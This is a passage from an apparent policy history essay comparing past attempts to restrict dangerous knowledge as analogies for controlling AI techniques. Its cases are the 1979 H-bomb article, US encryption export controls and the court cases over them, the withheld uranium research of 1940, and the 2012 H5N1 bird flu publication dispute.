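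The Department of Energy tried to warn each recipient that the letter was classified. On 13 September the federal appeals court in Chicago finally heard the magazine's case. Two days later the Justice Department obtained a restraining order in California against *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley that seemed about to print the letter. The *Madison Press Connection*, a newspaper in *The Progressive*'s home town, printed the letter the next day, 16 September, after learning of the order. The government had not known that the newspaper had a copy.

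On 17 September the government announced that it would drop both cases. It had orders against one magazine and one student newspaper, and it could not be sure who else had a copy of the letter.

There is little good evidence that Morland, Manning and Hansen each found the same secret separately. Babcock and O'Toole (1979), in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, reported that officials suspected scientists at the national laboratories of having helped the writers. Manning's articles reportedly repeated some of Morland's mistakes, which Manning's editor said was because both men had used the same public sources. Officials also saw similarities in wording between Hansen's letter and the government's secret court filings, some of which the government called more sensitive than Morland's article. If the letter drew on those filings, someone had leaked secret documents that the government produced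 in trying to suppress the article. The defence lawyers denied any breach of the court's order. Whether Hansen rediscovered the secret or received it from someone makes little difference to containment, because the injunction against *The Progressive* could not have stopped him in either case.

### What the delay was worth

The restraint lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The article then appeared in the November issue of *The Progressive*. That month, the magazine's *Wrestling with Leviathan* counted more than twenty-five publications and broadcasts in the court record that had stated at least part of the secret. An article written for some 40,000 subscribers had become international news. Wellerstein writes that journalists were bored when Morland finally explained his discovery at a press conference.

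No other country acquired a hydrogen bomb during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. Wellerstein takes this as a sign that information had never been the main obstacle. Countries lacked materials, experience with ordinary atomic bombs, and a large nuclear infrastructure. Few countries were in a position to try, so the record cannot prove that the article was harmless, but it gives no reason to think that blocking the article for six months prevented anything. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had already taken a different approach, using inspections to track nuclear materials rather than trying to control what people knew.

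The Department of Energy nevertheless told Congress that the Act had worked, since two courts had enforced it and only "unfortunate factual developments" had let the material out. Representative Paul McCloskey, who had followed the case closely, answered that the Act hadn't suppressed the information. He asked whether the threat of the law was a better weapon than the law itself, and the department's lawyer said this might well be true.

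The threat was expensive. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, put its legal costs at $150,000 in September 1979 and called the financial effect catastrophic (The Harvard Crimson, *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*). By the final settlement in September 1980, the defendants' bill had reached about $250,000, and Warren made them pay it themselves. For a small publisher, that bill might well outweigh the victory. The government agreed not to prosecute anyone. Some of its lawyers had already doubted that a prosecution could succeed after the government admitted it had accidentally declassified many of the same secrets.

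Because the government withdrew, the appeals court never decided whether Warren had been right. Wellerstein believes that the government backed down partly because it might have lost. Warren refused to remove his orders from the record, so government lawyers can still use them. But they are the preliminary rulings of a single trial judge, and no other court has to follow them. Restricted Data remains in force, and the Code of Federal Regulations still allows the government to classify information that private citizens generate on their own. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must now make that decision personally and in writing.

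## The attempt to control encryption, 1977 to 2000

Encryption is much more comparable to an AI technique than the hydrogen bomb was, because anyone with a computer can test an encryption method. From the late 1970s, the US government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption by pressuring researchers, conducting a criminal investigation and requiring export licences. It failed to stop the ideas from spreading, but during the 1990s it had a good deal of influence over the products people could buy.

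### How public-key encryption works

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key without anyone else getting it. Armies could send keys by courier, but strangers had no practical way to share one. In November 1976 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, and his student Whitfield Diffie published "New Directions in Cryptography", which removed the need to share a key in advance. In their scheme each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that person, and a private key, which is needed to decrypt it.

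Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned the idea into a working method, RSA, in April 1977. In a toy version, Alice picks two prime numbers, 2 and 11, and publishes their product, 22, together with the number 3. To send her the number 4, Bob raises it to the third power, gets 64, divides by 22 and sends the remainder, 20. Alice raises 20 to the seventh power, divides by 22 and gets the remainder 4. Seven is her private key, and anyone who knows the two primes can calculate it. Splitting 22 into 2 and 11 is easy, but RSA called for primes of about 100 digits or more, and nobody knew a practical way to recover primes that large from their product.

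The NSA had good reason to worry, since other governments might adopt ciphers it could not break. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) writes that the agency accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without classified material, but according to an internal history, it still regarded their technique as classified. Hung (2008) writes in *Managing Uncertainty* that James Ellis of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had discovered the principle some years earlier and had to keep it secret. That secrecy did not prevent Diffie and Hellman from discovering it independently in California.

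### The letter of July 1977

On 7 July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was planning a symposium at Cornell University that October. He warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on arms exports. The rules covered encryption devices and "technical data", which could include unclassified information useful for designing such a device. Meyer read the rules to mean that an author needed an export licence to send a paper to a foreign participant before the conference.

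Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* magazine discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency denied trying to suppress research, and Wallerstein notes that a Senate committee found that Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative. The NSA's own historian, Johnson (1998), writes in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* that the agency was looking hard for a way to stop cryptography from going public, and that Meyer had been pressing colleagues to use ITAR before he acted on his own.

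The institute suggested that authors send their papers to the State Department for clearance, where, Hung writes, the NSA would have reviewed them. Hellman instead asked Stanford's lawyer, who thought publishing was legal. The lawyer said the university would defend Hellman if the government prosecuted him, but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Hellman's graduate students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig were due to present papers at Cornell. On the lawyer's advice, they stood on the stage while Hellman, who had a permanent job, presented their work, and the government did not prosecute anyone.

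Meyer's letter came too late to contain the new cryptography. The Diffie-Hellman paper had been in print for eight months, and Hellman had already presented the ideas in Sweden. In August, *Scientific American* described RSA and told readers how to get the full report from MIT by post. About 7,000 people asked for it. MIT held the copies back while its lawyers checked the rules, then mailed them in December. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the publicity over Meyer's letter had helped draw public attention to the field.

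The legal threat was also weaker than it looked. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that ITAR was unconstitutional where it imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas developed by private researchers. The department did not circulate the opinion, and Hung writes that it came to light only in 1980, at a congressional hearing. Until then, researchers had to weigh the risk of prosecution without knowing that the government's own lawyers considered such restraints unconstitutional.

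### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA at about the time Meyer sent his letter. A committee of senior officials gave him three options: do nothing, ask Congress for new powers, or seek voluntary cooperation. One division of the agency favoured doing nothing, because a public argument might prompt other governments, especially in the Third World, to buy better cipher machines.

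Inman first sought legislation from Congress. The NSA's lawyers drafted a bill for a U.S. Cryptologic Board that could restrict sensitive material for up to five years, with prison terms of up to five years for anyone who disobeyed. Johnson calls the bill "basically dead on arrival", because Congress and President Carter's White House wanted less Pentagon control over commerce and universities.

The remaining option was cooperation, so Inman went to Berkeley. He made no progress with the faculty for an hour, until a vice chancellor asked them what they would do if he was telling the truth about the danger. The discussions that followed led the American Council on Education to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980, with money from the National Science Foundation. Its nine members included university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists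 nominated by professional societies.

The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. Instead, it proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser, but would not be bound by its decision. Hellman supported the plan. The only dissenter was George Davida, who had received a secrecy order two years earlier and feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one.

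By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, which the authors resolved with the agency. In one case the agency even helped Shamir get a secrecy order lifted. Accounts differ on how long the scheme lasted. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes over the years. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it ran for about a decade and "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. Perhaps the procedure formally survived after most researchers had stopped using it.

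The scheme suited a small field. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA had the expertise to judge those papers, but it worried that a "blockbuster" might get through because journals and security reviewers received each manuscript at the same time. Hellman saw a larger gap. He said that researchers usually gave talks before submitting anything, and that they would give a hundred talks about a paper they could not publish.

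The NSA also tried to influence research earlier, through funding. It reviewed cryptography proposals for the National Science Foundation, but had let through the one that supported RSA because it was worded so generally that nobody noticed the threat. In 1980 the agency objected to new proposals from Adleman and Rivest and suggested that they talk to it about NSA funding. Adleman feared that the agency would classify his results. The foundation funded both men anyway, on condition that they report anything that might need classifying.

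### PGP and the scanned book

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer new to cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program, and let a friend post it online for free. It used RSA and soon spread abroad. Reason's *Are Books and Brains Weapons?* reports that PGP's users included human rights defenders in the former Soviet Union and rebels in Burma. PGP mostly combined popular published techniques, and its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed, as Diffie and Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000).

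A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated whether Zimmermann had exported a munition by letting PGP onto the internet. The government dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason. His lawyer guessed that officials did not want a public argument about the policy. Diffie and Landau suspect that the decision had something to do with MIT Press's publication of PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The government had not tried to stop the book, and a jury might have wondered why Zimmermann was on trial for distributing something that a university press was selling.

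Others then used books to export the program itself. The source code of a later version left the United States legally as thousands of printed pages. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the scanning errors and released the result as PGP 5.0i ("i" for international). The export rules meant a great deal of tedious proofreading for the volunteers, but everyone else could download the finished program.

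The investigation made Zimmermann's life difficult and probably frightened other programmers. But it could not contain the program, which was on computers around the world before the grand jury met. A conviction would not have removed it from any of them.

### The same code on disk and on paper

Philip Karn, an engineer in San Diego, set out to show how strange the rule about paper was. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* had an appendix of encryption source code, and in 1994 the State Department told Karn that the book could be exported freely. He then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classified the disk as a munition.

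Karn appealed, and in June 1995 the Department of State confirmed its decision, reasoning that a user could turn the files on the disk into a working program "with little effort". Karn's lawyers complained that the department had not answered their main argument, that it had already released identical information in print.

The department's distinction between the book and the disk had some practical basis. Someone with the disk can run the code within minutes, while someone with the book must first type or scan it and correct the errors. That might stop a casual user. But the government was worried about foreign armies and intelligence services, which can hire typists, and only one person in each country has to type the code. Such a rule delays the first copy by a few days and hardly affects later ones.

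Karn sued and lost in a federal trial court in March 1996. In January 1997, the appeals court sent the case back because responsibility for encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department. It never decided whether the government could treat the disk and the book differently.

### Bernstein and the Snuffle program

Daniel Bernstein's challenge got further. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to ridicule the export rules. According to *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the rules controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that nobody should be able to reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd because a programmer could easily build an encryption system around any of the many public hash functions, and Snuffle showed how. It encrypted a message one character at a time, using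 a key that sender and receiver shared, so it was not a public-key system.

The source code filled fewer than four printed pages. It could not encrypt anything until a user supplied a hash function, which Bernstein had left out, and compiled the program into instructions a computer could run.

Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish three items: a paper explaining the mathematics, the source code, and instructions in English that were close to a word-for-word translation of the code. The department said he needed a licence for all three. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department conceded that he could publish the paper without a licence, but not the code or the English instructions.

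#### How the licensing worked

President Clinton moved control of most encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996, and the dispute continued over the department's rules. Posting encryption software on the internet counted as export unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. The department exempted most other software if it was already public, came from basic research or was available from foreign suppliers, but it did not extend these exemptions to encryption software. Printed source code was exempt, though the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

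Officials judged each application by whether the export was consistent with American "national security and foreign policy interests", and had no more specific standard. They had 90 days to decide or pass the application to the President, who had no deadline. A disappointed applicant could appeal within the department, which had to answer "within a reasonable time". The applicant could not ask a court to review the final decision.

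#### The 1999 ruling

On 6 May 1999 the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The main dispute was whether source code is speech or a kind of machine. The government argued that it could regulate source code for what it does, because a computer can run it without anyone understanding it. Judge Betty Fletcher replied that people write source code for other people to read, and that a computer cannot use it until someone compiles it. She wrote that cryptographers use code much as mathematicians use equations, to state a method exactly and let colleagues test it. She also rejected the argument that code loses its protection as speech if it has any practical function, because computers would soon respond to spoken commands and the government could hardly claim the power to license talking on those grounds.

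Fletcher had found that the code was expression, so she treated the licensing scheme as a prior restraint. Such a scheme needs clear limits on officials' discretion, a short deadline for decisions and prompt access to a judge, and this one had none of these. The government did not argue that publishing Snuffle would endanger the country directly and immediately, so the court did not have to apply the strict test from the Pentagon Papers case.

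Fletcher called the holding narrow. The court did not say that all software is speech, and it gave no opinion on object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. A scheme with a precise standard, firm deadlines and judicial review might have survived. However, she added that a policy aimed at stopping the flow of scientific ideas, rather than encryption products, would seem to "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment".

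Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought that encryption source code was more like a tool than speech, because most people who download it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in how the author expressed an idea. He agreed that Bernstein himself used code to communicate, and would have let him argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his work. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but thought Nelson's view had merit, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

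Nelson was probably right about most users, but the licensing rule also applied to people who were plainly exchanging ideas. It required a cryptographer to get a licence before posting four pages of incomplete code, and applicants could not know in advance what officials would allow.

#### How the case ended

The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, ordered a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government changed its rules before the rehearing. According to Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court in April 2000. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in July 2003 the trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, held that he no longer had standing to sue.

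The 1999 opinion therefore binds no court, although judges may still find its reasoning persuasive. Patel's earlier decisions remain in the law reports. In 1996 she became the first judge to hold that source code is speech under the First Amendment, but other judges do not have to follow a trial court's rulings.

### What *Junger v. Daley* left as law

The appeals decision that still stands came in the case of Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland. He had written a textbook, *Computers and the Law*, and wanted to post encryption programs online. The government told him he could export the book freely but needed a licence for the programs. In 1998 a federal trial court in Ohio ruled against him. It said that people overwhelmingly export encryption source code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas".

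On 4 April 2000 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. That holding binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

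*Junger* was a more limited victory than people often claim. The court did not strike down the export rules. It said that judges should consider what code can do when deciding how strictly to examine a restriction, and that national security can sometimes outweigh the interest in free exchange. Because the rules had just changed, it sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new ones. A government that wants to restrict published source code in those four states has to justify the restriction under the First Amendment, but *Junger* leaves open whether the restriction would survive.

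Given this record, Mark and Scher's prediction that courts would protect training algorithms as speech is reasonable, particularly for a method explained in prose and equations. The State Department eventually agreed that Bernstein could publish that kind of explanation. But none of the three encryption cases produced a final appeals ruling on whether the government could require a licence for publishing code. As with the Invention Secrecy Act, the government changed its position before a court could settle the question.

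### The rules since 2000

The Commerce Department issued the new rules on 14 January 2000. Companies could now sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers, usually after a single technical review. Anyone could post publicly available source code on the internet without waiting for permission, as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address by the time they posted it. The rules still banned knowingly sending encryption to a few countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Diffie and Landau report that the industry saw the change as a victory.

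The rules have since been loosened further. Since March 2021 the Commerce Department has required notice for public source code only if it uses "non-standard cryptography", broadly meaning proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted. Reason writes that technology companies must notify the department before they publish new encryption software, which is now too broad. Published code that uses standard methods is outside the export regulations and needs no licence, and the same is true of other published code once its author has sent the notice.

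### What the weakened products achieved

If the aim was to keep people from learning how strong encryption works, the controls failed almost completely. But Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, argue that although the government could not control research, it soon found a better target in what companies put in their products, which it could control.

This worked because American companies dominated the world market for computers and software and typically made more than half their sales abroad. Encryption has to be built into a product from the beginning, and maintaining separate versions for American and foreign customers was expensive. Foreign customers would also know they were getting the worse version. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption everywhere, and the export rules reduced the security of Americans who could legally use stronger encryption.

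In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the company RSA Data Security agreed on quick export approval for products using approved methods with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data, was about 65,000 times harder to break this way. When Netscape added encryption to its web browser, it made a strong edition for the United States and a weak one for other countries.

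The 40-bit limit helped the NSA less than it may seem, because the agency was better off when most people used no encryption at all. An agency that intercepts millions of messages has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record each one. If everyone used even weak encryption, it could not read the messages in time to pick out the interesting ones.

Hung credits the NSA with recognising early that mass-market encryption was inevitable and setting out to weaken and delay it. This account fits the 1990s better than the 1970s, when the agency missed the importance of the RSA grant and asked Congress for a law that had no chance of passing. The NSA seems to have arrived at a workable policy after more ambitious ones failed.

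It is hard to say how much the policy delayed the spread of encryption. In August 2000, almost 24 years after "New Directions in Cryptography", Diffie and Landau wrote that encryption protected only a minuscule fraction of the world's communications. But they blamed technical and commercial problems as well as politics. Encryption costs a lot to set up and brings little benefit until nearly everyone has it. Inman, looking back, thought people outside governments had hardly wanted it: "You had a supply but no demand for it." If he was right, the export rules did little to cause the slow start. They probably mattered most in the 1990s, when the web had created demand and companies shipped weak products because officials would not approve strong ones. A delay of several years in that period seems plausible, though nobody can observe what would have happened without the rules.

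The government was much less successful when it asked people to choose encryption that it could decrypt. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. A copy of each key would be kept for officials with legal authority to listen. Almost every written comment on the plan opposed it, according to the National Research Council. The government adopted the standard anyway, but few people bought the chips.

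Foreign companies could also use the published methods, and they did not need an American licence. Johnson cites a March 1994 study that found some 1,952 encryption products in 33 countries, and notes that DES was widely used abroad despite export restrictions. The policy could last only as long as customers preferred American software with weak security to foreign software with better security, and electronic commerce made weak security expensive for them.

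### What the weakened products cost

Hellman had warned in 1977 that poor commercial cryptography would itself threaten national security. Inman later largely agreed. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the decision again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could produce encryption that protected companies' secrets as well as the government's. He was thinking of the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter, which he blamed on weak encryption and poor security outside the government.

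The export rules did some damage that outlasted them. They had also limited RSA keys to 512 bits, which is weaker than it sounds because an attacker can factor the number used in the key instead of trying every possible key. Web servers and browsers kept the code for these "export-grade" keys to stay compatible with old software, and many never removed it. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that let someone controlling part of a network trick a modern browser and server into using the weak keys from the 1990s. By then, breaking a 512-bit RSA key took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing power. The Logjam team found that about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable to its attack, fifteen years after the government stopped requiring weak keys.

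## Research withheld before printing: uranium in 1940 and bird flu in 2012

In 1940, American physicists set up a scheme to withhold uranium research from publication, without any order from the government. It was stricter than the arrangement American cryptographers accepted forty years later, when they agreed to show their papers to the NSA. In 2011 and 2012, virologists, journal editors and two governments argued over whether to print the details of two bird flu studies. Both cases arose after a discovery but before its full publication, when few people know the method and containment should be easiest.

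### Szilard's first attempt

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis to England, began looking for a way to release nuclear energy. He realised that if a neutron could break up a nucleus and release two more neutrons, each could break up another nucleus, and the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

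In January 1939 news reached New York that neutrons could split uranium, a process called fission. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep further work secret, but Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing if fission released neutrons, and said he would cable if they decided to. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission did release neutrons.

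The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Fermi gave way to Szilard and Edward Teller and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. Szilard's friends then recruited two prominent British physicists, a rival team in Washington and the journal's editor, who handled nearly all important American physics papers. Under their plan, authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but only cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would see the manuscripts.

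Joliot refused, calling the proposal very reasonable but too late because the American press had already reported neutrons from uranium. The report concerned a harmless side effect that the Washington team had observed, but a later news release wrongly said that the French had merely confirmed the Washington result. Joliot also refused because he believed in open science and needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. He doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and he expected the private manuscripts to reach Germany anyway.

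Columbia then released its papers, and on 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and Weart credits the French paper with prompting official research programmes in Germany and Britain. Only Columbia had been running a similar experiment, so a pact to withhold results might have gained some time.

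### What the physicists withheld in 1940

Scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but Americans kept publishing. In April 1940, Szilard could get no more from the US government's uranium committee than an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves.

In February he had already sent the *Physical Review* a paper of his own, in which he calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the journal not to print it yet. He then persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

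The best-known result that Szilard helped to suppress was Anderson and Fermi's finding, in spring 1940, that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor of the kind Szilard planned needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Carbon, in the form of graphite, seemed the only practical choice, but until then nobody knew how many neutrons it absorbed. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who had let Columbia publish the year before, made the same request, and Fermi kept the figure secret.

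In May 1940, Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy, and Turner asked the journal to delay publishing his.

Either nobody had warned Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, or they saw no connection between their work and fission. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed their account of the first step in the process that Turner had predicted. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was writing to journal editors to propose that they send him papers on fission before publication. His committee would decide by post which to hold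 back. Those papers would go to a limited number of researchers, and Breit expected the journals to print them eventually with their original dates.

Within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, although no law required anyone to cooperate. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. When the editors agreed, France was falling to the German army and Joliot could no longer publish first. Secrecy lasted through the war. The *Physical Review* did not publish the discovery of plutonium until several months after the bombing of Nagasaki, according to a Slashdot post by karvind, *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*.

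### Whether the silence misled Germany

Later in 1940 German scientists made their own measurement of carbon's absorption and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They used heavy water instead, but never got enough of it. Weart writes that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Arvin Quist, whose history of classification Mark and Scher quote, thinks it might have significantly changed Germany's weapons programme.

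Those claims are cautious for good reasons. The Americans' silence left the German error uncorrected but didn't cause it. The historian Mark Walker has pointed out that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the problem to impurities in the graphite, and that army officials kept to heavy water because purifying enough graphite looked too expensive. If so, they might have learned little from the American figure. Even with a working reactor, Germany would also have been a long way from a bomb.

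The silence also hurt America's friends. French physicists who escaped to England were committed to heavy water, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice. Anderson and Fermi's figure could have corrected their mistake too.

By 1940 anyone could read that neutrons split uranium, that each fission releases more neutrons, and that a rare form of the metal, uranium-235, splits most readily. Breit's committee could not hide the possibility of a bomb from a government that employed physicists, but it could hide which routes looked promising. That was useful because a rival lost months of work and scarce materials on each wrong route it tried.

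### The two bird flu papers

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 did not spread easily from person to person. It had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though doctors had probably missed milder cases. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo, had reached a similar result in a different way. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government had funded both projects.

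The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee that advises the US government, reviewed the manuscripts that autumn. In December it recommended that the journals print the findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that authorised researchers would get the full versions. The board could only advise, so the plan depended on the authors and journals agreeing.

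Szilard had wanted to hide even the fact that fission released neutrons. The biosecurity board wanted the world to know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, because health officials needed the warning and Fouchier had already announced it in Malta. But knowing that something is possible also helps rivals, as it probably helped DeepSeek match o1.

In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting recommended publishing both papers in full. The researchers presented more data there and revised their manuscripts, and the US board met again on 29 and 30 March. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific clarifications.

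The majority still thought both papers could be misused, but not soon or directly, because the modified viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New evidence also suggested that knowing the mutations might help officials watch for dangerous strains in birds and other animals. The majority feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be withholding useful health information. The majority added that Fouchier's paper should not include anything further that would help someone make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air.

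The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was immediately dangerous because his viruses seemed to them about as lethal as the original strain. They also doubted its benefits, because existing surveillance could not spot a highly transmissible virus before it spread, and the mutations that arose in a laboratory might not be the ones to look for in nature.

It is hard to know how much the vote reflected a new view of the risk. Board member Michael Osterholm complained that a classified security briefing that influenced many of his colleagues was incomplete and useless. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that officials had also judged the plan to share details with vetted experts too difficult and had in effect withdrawn it. Members therefore had to choose between full publication and none. Some who voted for publication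 might have preferred the December plan had it still been available.

### A licence to send a manuscript abroad

The argument in America surprised the Dutch government. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), many officials wanted to stop the paper and turned to export control because they had no law for the purpose. Under a 2009 European Union regulation, anyone sending listed "dual-use" technology (technology with both civilian and military uses) outside the EU, even by email, needed a licence. The list included H5N1 and the technology for producing it. The regulation exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain.

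An author who wanted to publish had to ask permission first, as with the American export licences for encryption. Fouchier's group at first said it would not apply for a licence, as CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported. Exporting without one carried a penalty of up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

On 19 April 2012 the responsible state secretary, Henk Bleker, told parliament that publication was not banned, but that sending the manuscript abroad required a licence. Henk van Gerven, a Socialist member, called this scientific censorship, according to the Tweede Kamer's *VAO vogelgrieponderzoek Erasmus MC* (2012). Both men had a point, since Bleker had not refused anything, but publishing in *Science* without his permission would have been a crime.

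Four days later, thirty experts met at the foreign ministry in The Hague to discuss the risks and benefits. The Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012) lists Fouchier, Kawaoka, representatives of both journals and the WHO, and officials from Indonesia and Vietnam as attending. Fouchier applied for the licence under protest on 24 April and received it on 27 April. In his letter to parliament in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, Bleker (2012) said he had considered the American board's advice and the US government's acceptance of it when making his decision. *Science* published the paper in June, about a month after *Nature* published Kawaoka's.

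The licence requirement therefore delayed publication very little. It also came too late to keep the method inside Europe, because Fouchier had submitted his manuscript to *Science* the previous autumn and the American board had read the original and revised versions.

#### The rulings of 2013 and 2015

The Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement, and in September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. According to a summary by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Fouchier argued that his project was basic research into how flu viruses spread, and that it relied on techniques and mutations already in print. The court answered that showing how to make a virus transmissible was a practical goal, and that his team had used known methods to reach new results. It interpreted both exemptions narrowly because the regulation existed mainly to prevent the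 spread of weapons of mass destruction. The court also took *Science*'s willingness to print the paper as a sign that it was new, according to Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*.

On that reasoning, the public-domain exemption does little for an author before publication. A paper new enough for a good journal isn't yet in the public domain, and once it is published there is little left to license. The author has to rely on the exemption for basic research, which the court denied to work with a practical aim. Few applied scientists could meet that test, and the court said researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic.

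In June 2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence. It found that the district court should not have heard the case, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, and so had suffered no harm that a court could remedy. The Dutch government considered its approach vindicated, which seems doubtful, since the only ruling in its favour no longer stood. The Dutch biosecurity researcher van der Bruggen (2015) concluded in *Gain-of-Function Debate* that the legal basis for licensing such publications was still unclear.

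He told Arms Control Law that Dutch scientists generally assumed they still had to apply for an export licence, and that anyone who objected would have to sue before applying. The case was the first in which a European government required such a licence for a scientific paper. It showed that a European government could impose this requirement and obtain compliance, but it did not establish that the requirement was lawful.

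Under the rule, publishing in a Dutch journal also did not formally count as exporting, even though readers abroad could have the paper within minutes. No one knew how to apply the rule to a conference talk or a conversation in a bar. In a 2011 European Commission survey, about half of the 21 member states that replied had no experience of enforcing controls on technology sent in intangible form. Héau (2025), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, still describes difficulties in applying export controls to universities.

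### Why sharing with trusted researchers was hard

The board's December plan looks much like Breit's. Both were meant to keep dangerous material out of print and get the full paper to people who needed it. Breit set his up in a few weeks by writing letters. The bird flu plan never started, although board members who disagreed about Fouchier's paper agreed that the world urgently needed a way to share sensitive findings selectively.

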